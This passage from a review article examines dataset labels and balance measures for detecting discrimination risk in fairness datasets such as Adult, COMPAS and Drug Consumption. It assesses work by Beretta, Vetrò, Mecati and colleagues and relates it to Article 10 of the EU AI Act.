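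Bao and colleagues argue that datasets of this kind are poor benchmarks because algorithm designers treat the recorded outcomes as the truth. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that, according to Northpointe, the COMPAS data lack several risk factors the score uses. It still credits the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness.

Adult has a different weakness, an outcome that depends on an arbitrary cutoff. At $50,000, 76 per cent of all people in the dataset and 88 per cent of black people fall into the unfavourable category. A cutoff of $30,000 would give different base rates, and probably a different w, from the same data. It is also hard to say what decision a model predicting this outcome would serve. *Retiring Adult* (2021) presented new datasets for fairness research, and Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) offer a collection of 44 in *Bias Begins with Data*.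 They list contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and serious coding mistakes among the known faults of three popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

Researchers have been slow to abandon Adult and COMPAS. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of Adult and 30 of COMPAS in the literature it reviewed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) replaced Adult with newer census data but kept COMPAS. Beretta and colleagues had more reason to use both datasets in 2021, when much of this criticism was new or still to come, though Barenstein's correction had been public since 2019. Because they already knew what ProPublica had found, they could not use COMPAS to test whether the label predicts discrimination that nobody has yet observed.

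### Cannabis use and "ethnic minorities"

In Drug Consumption, ten of the 33 black respondents (30 per cent) and seven of the 26 Asian respondents (27 per cent) counted as cannabis users, compared with 68 per cent of white respondents. The authors treat use as the unfavourable outcome, so a model that relied on ethnicity would tend to favour these two minorities. The authors, however, conclude that Drug Consumption and Adult reveal possible future bias "in the detriment of ethnic minorities". The 59 black and Asian respondents also account for about 84 per cent of Drug Consumption's chi-squared. Its w, the highest of the three datasets, therefore comes mainly from low cannabis use in these two groups.

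A model could still harm black and Asian users if, for example, a clinic used its predictions to offer treatment and might therefore overlook them. This risk depends on the model's purpose, which the label does not record.

Some of the other minorities had higher rates than white respondents, but the evidence is weak because the groups were small. The White/Black and White/Asian groups had 20 people each, and chance could easily produce their rates of 70 and 80 per cent if the true rate were 68 per cent. The 63 people in the "Other" category had a rate of 79 per cent, which is at the edge of what chance would explain.

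All three Black/Asian respondents were users, and the 95 per cent interval given earlier for their group runs from 0.40 to 0.99. The probability that the true rate lies below x is x⁴, and the interval's limits are the values of x at which this probability equals 0.025 and 0.975. The white rate is well inside the interval. If the group's true rate were the same as the white rate, three people drawn at random from the group would all be users 31 per cent of the time.

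"Ethnic minorities" is too broad for the other datasets too. In COMPAS, Hispanic and Asian defendants had lower base rates than white defendants. In Adult, Asian and Pacific Islander people were slightly more likely than white people to earn over $50,000. The case for a warning is much stronger for black people in both datasets, and for Native Americans in Adult.

### The limitations Beretta states

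In section 4.8 of her dissertation, Beretta uses three terms from Friedler and colleagues to explain why the data alone cannot settle such questions. The "construct space" contains what a developer wants to know about people, the "observed space" contains the recorded data, and the "decision space" contains the predictions. In COMPAS, these would correspond to actual reoffending, arrests and risk scores.

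In these terms, her method assumes the worst case, in which the groups differ only in the observed space. She thinks this case is also the more common one today, but gives no evidence of how common it is. The chapter still repeats the claim that ProPublica's finding could be anticipated from the COMPAS base rates, though by her own account those rates would look the same whether black defendants reoffended more often or police simply arrested them more often.

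Beretta thinks the biggest gap in predictive systems is that developers cannot measure the error in going from data to reality. She also says that her method does not remove or reduce bias. She hopes to add a margin of error and suggests setting it with resampling techniques, such as duplicating records from small groups or discarding some from large ones. Resampling would show how sensitive a model is to the makeup of its training set, but duplicating the three Black/Asian respondents would provide no information about anyone else in that group.

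## Later experiments, tools and citations

Beretta and colleagues trained no model, so their paper could not show that a worrying label leads to an unfair classification model. Nobody appears to have tested this for the four modules since. Vetrò and two colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino, Marco Torchiano and Mariachiara Mecati, did test the related idea that unfairness is more likely when some groups in the training data are much smaller than others.

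Vetrò (2021), in *Imbalanced data as risk factor of discriminating automated decisions*, gives the example of a program that predicts which machine parts will soon break. One supplier sells several million parts a year, another a few thousand and a third fewer than a thousand. The program will probably be most accurate for the largest supplier's parts, which make up most of its examples. When the records describe people, the same difference in accuracy could lead to worse decisions for members of a small group.

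### Measuring balance

A balance measure is a single number for how evenly records are spread over the groups of an attribute. Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati (2021), in *A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk*, compared four of them, scaled to run from 0 (most uneven) to 1 (equal groups). If an attribute has m groups and f is the share of each, the formulas are:

- Gini: m/(m − 1) × (1 − Σf²)
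- Shannon: −(Σ f ln f) / ln m
- Simpson: (1/Σf² − 1) / (m − 1)
- Imbalance ratio: the smallest share divided by the largest

In the Gini formula, Σf² is the chance that two people drawn at random belong to the same group. The ethnic shares in COMPAS are 0.514, 0.341, 0.082, 0.056, 0.005 and 0.002. Their squares add up to 0.391, so the Gini index is 6/5 × 0.609, or 0.73. In Adult, the shares are 0.855, 0.096, 0.031, 0.010 and 0.008. Their squares add up to 0.741, so the index is 5/4 × 0.259, or 0.32. COMPAS scores much higher because it has two large groups, while Adult has one.

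The three researchers first compared the measures with their own judgement of some invented distributions. The imbalance ratio matched their judgement in 88 per cent of cases, Simpson in 67 per cent, and Gini and Shannon in 58 per cent. Gini was often too lenient. For example, it gave 0.91 to a set of eight groups in which four were nine times as large as the other four. The imbalance ratio can be too strict, since a single empty group reduces it to 0.

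### Six datasets

Vetrò and colleagues then looked for a link between balance and unfairness in six datasets: COMPAS, Adult, Taiwanese credit card data, German credit records, data on young offenders in Catalonia, and data on Portuguese school students. For COMPAS and the young offenders, they used risk scores already in the data. For the other four, they trained a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting one of two outcomes, on 70 per cent of the records and tested it on the rest.

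They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the rates of positive predictions, true positives and false positives. When an attribute had more than two groups, they averaged the differences over all pairs. Counting the students' two subjects separately gave them 30 attributes to compare. If imbalance predicts unfairness, the rank correlations between balance and unfairness should be negative.

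| | Positive predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | −0.28 | −0.47 | 0.01 |
| Shannon | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| Simpson | −0.44 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Imbalance ratio | −0.51 | −0.67 | −0.29 |

With 30 independent points, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.36 one time in 20. The correlations for true positives are stronger than that, but none of those for false positives are. That failure is awkward because false positives were central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

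The two datasets with Gini values worked out above, COMPAS and Adult, show the problem. For ethnicity in COMPAS, the average differences between groups were 0.25 in positive predictions, 0.29 in true positives and 0.20 in false positives. For race in Adult, they were 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. COMPAS therefore had more unfair predictions on every measure, even though its Gini score was better, and the Shannon and Simpson indices misordered the two datasets in the same way. The effect size w from the 2021 label does rank COMPAS as the riskier dataset, at 0.143 against 0.100 for Adult. This is the closest these results come to a test of w, but one pair of datasets is far too little to validate it.

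Vetrò and colleagues attribute the skewed COMPAS scores mainly to the larger number of black defendants in the data. But the scores already existed when ProPublica compiled its file, so the file's ethnic mix cannot have caused their errors. The same objection applies to the young offenders. Vetrò and colleagues acknowledge that they know nothing about the models behind the existing scores and that other factors may have affected the results.

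Chance may also explain some of the link. If two groups have the same true rate of 50 per cent, their observed rates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average when each group has ten people, but by less than two when each has 1,000. Unequal datasets tend to contain very small groups, so they will look more unfair even when the model treats everyone alike. For example, COMPAS has only five Native American reoffenders, but five of the 15 pairs of groups in its average include Native Americans. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) notes that researchers had not connected the theoretical properties of fairness measures with different levels of imbalance.

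### Thousands of altered datasets

The group next changed the balance of one dataset deliberately. In *Detecting Discrimination Risk in Automated Decision-Making Systems with Balance Measures*, Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2021) altered the sizes of the education groups in the credit card data to produce 2,500 versions, and trained a logistic regression on each. The correlations between balance and unfairness were all negative but extremely weak, between −0.018 and −0.103. Even the strongest corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variation in ranks. Most were statistically significant only because there were so many versions. The researchers nonetheless concluded that balance can identify a risk of unfairness.

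When the same set of group sizes was assigned to different education groups, the balance measures hardly changed, as one would expect from their formulas, but unfairness varied irregularly, especially in the least balanced versions. Unfairness evidently depends on which group is small, and no balance measure contains that information.

In *Identifying Imbalance Thresholds in Input Data*, Mecati, Adrignola and colleagues (2022) extended the experiments to seven datasets, including Adult and Drug Consumption, and four types of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and k-nearest neighbours. For attributes with two groups, the correlations between balance and unfairness ranged from about zero to −0.41. For attributes with more groups, such as ethnicity, they ranged from −0.045 to +0.133. This is practically no link, and in some cases better balance went with slightly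 more unfairness.

They also looked for cutoffs that would be useful in practice. If the training data scored below a certain balance, the model's unfairness should exceed a certain level. They set the cutoffs on one batch of altered datasets and tested them on another batch made from the same originals. The approximate averages were:

| | Two groups | More than two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair classifiers with a warning | 75% | 60% |
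| Fair classifiers with a warning | 70% | 65% |
| Warnings that were correct | 85% | 80% |
| All verdicts that were correct | 70% | 55% |

Mecati and colleagues conclude that the cutoffs respond to risk but tend to overestimate it. The table suggests that the cutoffs performed worse than that. With two groups, a fair classifier was almost as likely to get a warning as an unfair one, and with more groups, the fair classifier was slightly more likely to get one. Most warnings were correct only because more than 80 per cent of the classifiers, according to these averages, exceeded the unfairness cutoff. Flagging every dataset without examining it would have been right more often. Some combinations of measure, criterion and model did better than the average, but a developer would need to know in advance which ones to trust.

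### Combined attributes

Beretta and colleagues had planned to extend their label to combinations such as black women. Mecati, Torchiano and colleagues, including De Martin, studied such combinations in *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable* (2023). They applied balance measures to eight groups, formed by combining two sexes with four levels of education, again using altered versions of the credit card data.

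The balance of the eight groups was largely predictable from the balance of sex and of education separately. Together they accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the Gini index but only 54 per cent of that in the imbalance ratio. Unfairness was less predictable, with between 39 and 63 per cent of its variation explained. A developer who has checked a model for unfairness by sex and by education therefore still needs to check combinations of the two. The balance of the eight groups had a moderate negative correlation with unfairness towards them.

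Mecati and colleagues also combined the protected attributes with the outcome, so that women who defaulted and women who paid became separate groups. The shares of these groups are the same figures that appear in the inclusiveness module of the 2021 label. Mecati and colleagues report that including the outcome generally improved the detection of unfairness, though not for every combination of measures.

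However, balance is a poor way to summarise those shares. If two groups are the same size and each has a default rate of 10 per cent, the Gini index of the four combinations of group and outcome is 0.79. If one group never defaulted and the other defaulted 20 per cent of the time, the index would be 0.77. It barely changes, although the gap in default rates goes from zero to 20 percentage points.

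Mecati's doctoral dissertation, *A Study on Data Imbalance* (2023), gathered the research on balance. Torchiano supervised it, and Vetrò was co-supervisor. No one seems to have published an independent test of the four measures as warnings of unfairness.

### What each approach misses

A balance measure that leaves out the outcome can't show how people fared. Two groups of 500 would have a perfect Gini index of 1 even if 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other had the bad outcome. The 2021 label would show both rates and a large effect size (w = 0.6).

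Rates by group have the reverse weakness, since they don't show whether the groups differ in size. If 950 people belong to one group and 50 to another, and half of each have the bad outcome, the rates are equal and w is 0. The Gini index of 0.19 correctly indicates that a model would have few examples from the smaller group. The 2021 label includes this information in its diverseness module, but a reader who looked only at w or the rates would miss it.

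Neither approach can detect wrongly recorded outcomes, such as arrests used as a stand-in for crimes. These errors may well be the greater danger, since tests on a range of datasets, models and fairness measures have found that they matter more than under-representation, which has had more attention.

### Lotfi's web application

The only known software for the four modules is the web application that Lotfi built for the 2023 master's thesis. A user uploads a dataset as a CSV file, sees its first rows, picks columns and a module, and selects the values to compare. The application then returns a table and a chart. A packaged version comes with four datasets. Anyone who runs the application can add a module by writing its formula in Python, describing the input form in a second file and adding the module's name to a list.

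The application makes the method easier to use. Users can choose any column, so they are not limited to ethnicity, but they must also decide what counts as a protected attribute and what counts as an outcome. The application could not yet export its results as a PDF, which Lotfi left for later.

Lotfi ran it on Adult, COMPAS and the drug data. The captions of the COMPAS charts pair race with the risk score, while Beretta and colleagues used new arrests, so this was not a straightforward replication of the 2021 results. The thesis discusses usability and other standards of software quality at length but reports no trial with users, and nobody else appears to have published one.

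Lotfi's suggested additions include the Gini coefficient. The formula in the thesis is meant to be the one economists use for income inequality, where 0 means perfect equality. It differs from the balance measure of the same name, on which equal groups score 1.

### Extended Data Briefs

In 2025, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, in *Experience*, proposed a broader label, the Extended Data Brief. De Martin and Torchiano were among the authors, as was Alessandro Fabris, whose earlier "data briefs" (short descriptions of datasets used in fairness research) provided the format. The new version adds three kinds of measurement:

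- Data quality, from six measures adapted from the ISO standard, covering outliers, missing values and consistency.
- Balance, from the same four measures as before.
- Documentation, from a checklist based mainly on "Datasheets for Datasets", with 1 for each item of information that is available and 0 for each that is missing.

A balance measure is highlighted when it falls below a cutoff, such as 0.40 for Gini or 0.30 for Simpson. The cutoffs come from *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures* (Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano, 2022). Race in Adult falls below all four cutoffs. Ethnicity in COMPAS falls below only the imbalance ratio cutoff, and its Simpson index of 0.31 is just above the cutoff for that measure.

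The brief also has a risk label for each of six ethical problems from an existing survey of the ethics of algorithms. Rondina and colleagues calculate the labels by converting every measure to a risk between 0 and 1 and averaging the risks within each kind of measurement, using only the Simpson index for balance. For each problem, they then average the results for the kinds they consider relevant. The label for "unfair outcomes", for instance, uses quality and balance, while the one for "transformative effects" (changes to how society is organised) uses only balance.

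In the Adult dataset, the Simpson figures give an average balance risk of about 0.66. The quality risk is 0.03 because the records are complete and consistent. The risk of unfair outcomes is the mean of the two, about 0.34. Including data quality therefore roughly halves the reported risk, although complete and consistent records do not make the groups more equal or the outcomes fairer.

Rondina and colleagues tried the briefs on eight popular datasets: Adult, COMPAS, South German Credit, Communities and Crime, Bank Marketing, Law School, MovieLens and Credit Card Default. Their discussion appears to contain at least one mistake. They give South German Credit a 65 per cent risk of "misguided evidence", but their rule for that risk combines quality and documentation, which gives about 34 per cent. The 65 per cent figure matches documentation alone, which is their rule for "inscrutable evidence".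 They had no input from experts in the datasets' fields, and they present the work as a demonstration that the approach is feasible.

The Extended Data Brief uses none of the 2021 method's four modules. It doesn't report rates by group or measure dependence between a protected attribute and an outcome. It is closer to the label that Beretta, Vetrò, Lepri and De Martin proposed in 2018, because it includes ISO metrics and covers disproportion.

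### Citations and use

As of mid-2026, Crossref, a registry that tracks references between scholarly works, counted ten works citing the 2021 paper. At least three papers that cite it have Vetrò as an author. Two 2021 papers, one by Vetrò and colleagues and one by Mecati and colleagues, mention it as related work on labelling datasets, and Rondina and colleagues cite it once, in a list of studies that highlight the characteristics of data. None of these three papers applies the method. Lotfi's thesis applies it, but two of the 2021 paper's authors supervised the thesis. No published critique or independent replication has turned up, which may explain why the errors in the formula and the inclusiveness figures have attracted no comment.

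Datasheets and the Dataset Nutrition Label have had more influence, even within this group. Datasheets supplied most of the checklist in the Extended Data Briefs, and Vetrò and colleagues call the Label an inspiration. This influence on researchers does not mean that people use either one to document datasets. Rondina and colleagues found that, on average, 65 per cent of the information on their checklist was missing for the eight datasets. For Adult, the documentation covered only 14 per cent of the items on how the data were collected. Most of these datasets are older than the datasheets proposal, so the result is weak evidence of how often people document new ones. But it shows that nobody had filled the gaps in some of the most widely used datasets in fairness research.

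### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

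Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe a particular statistic for examining data for bias. The 2021 label could help with that examination by showing group shares and outcome rates, but it could not establish that the data are representative without an outside benchmark. The label also needs a column for ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive data. Article 10 allows providers to process such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, when they cannot otherwise detect and correct bias.

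As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in products already under EU safety rules from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.
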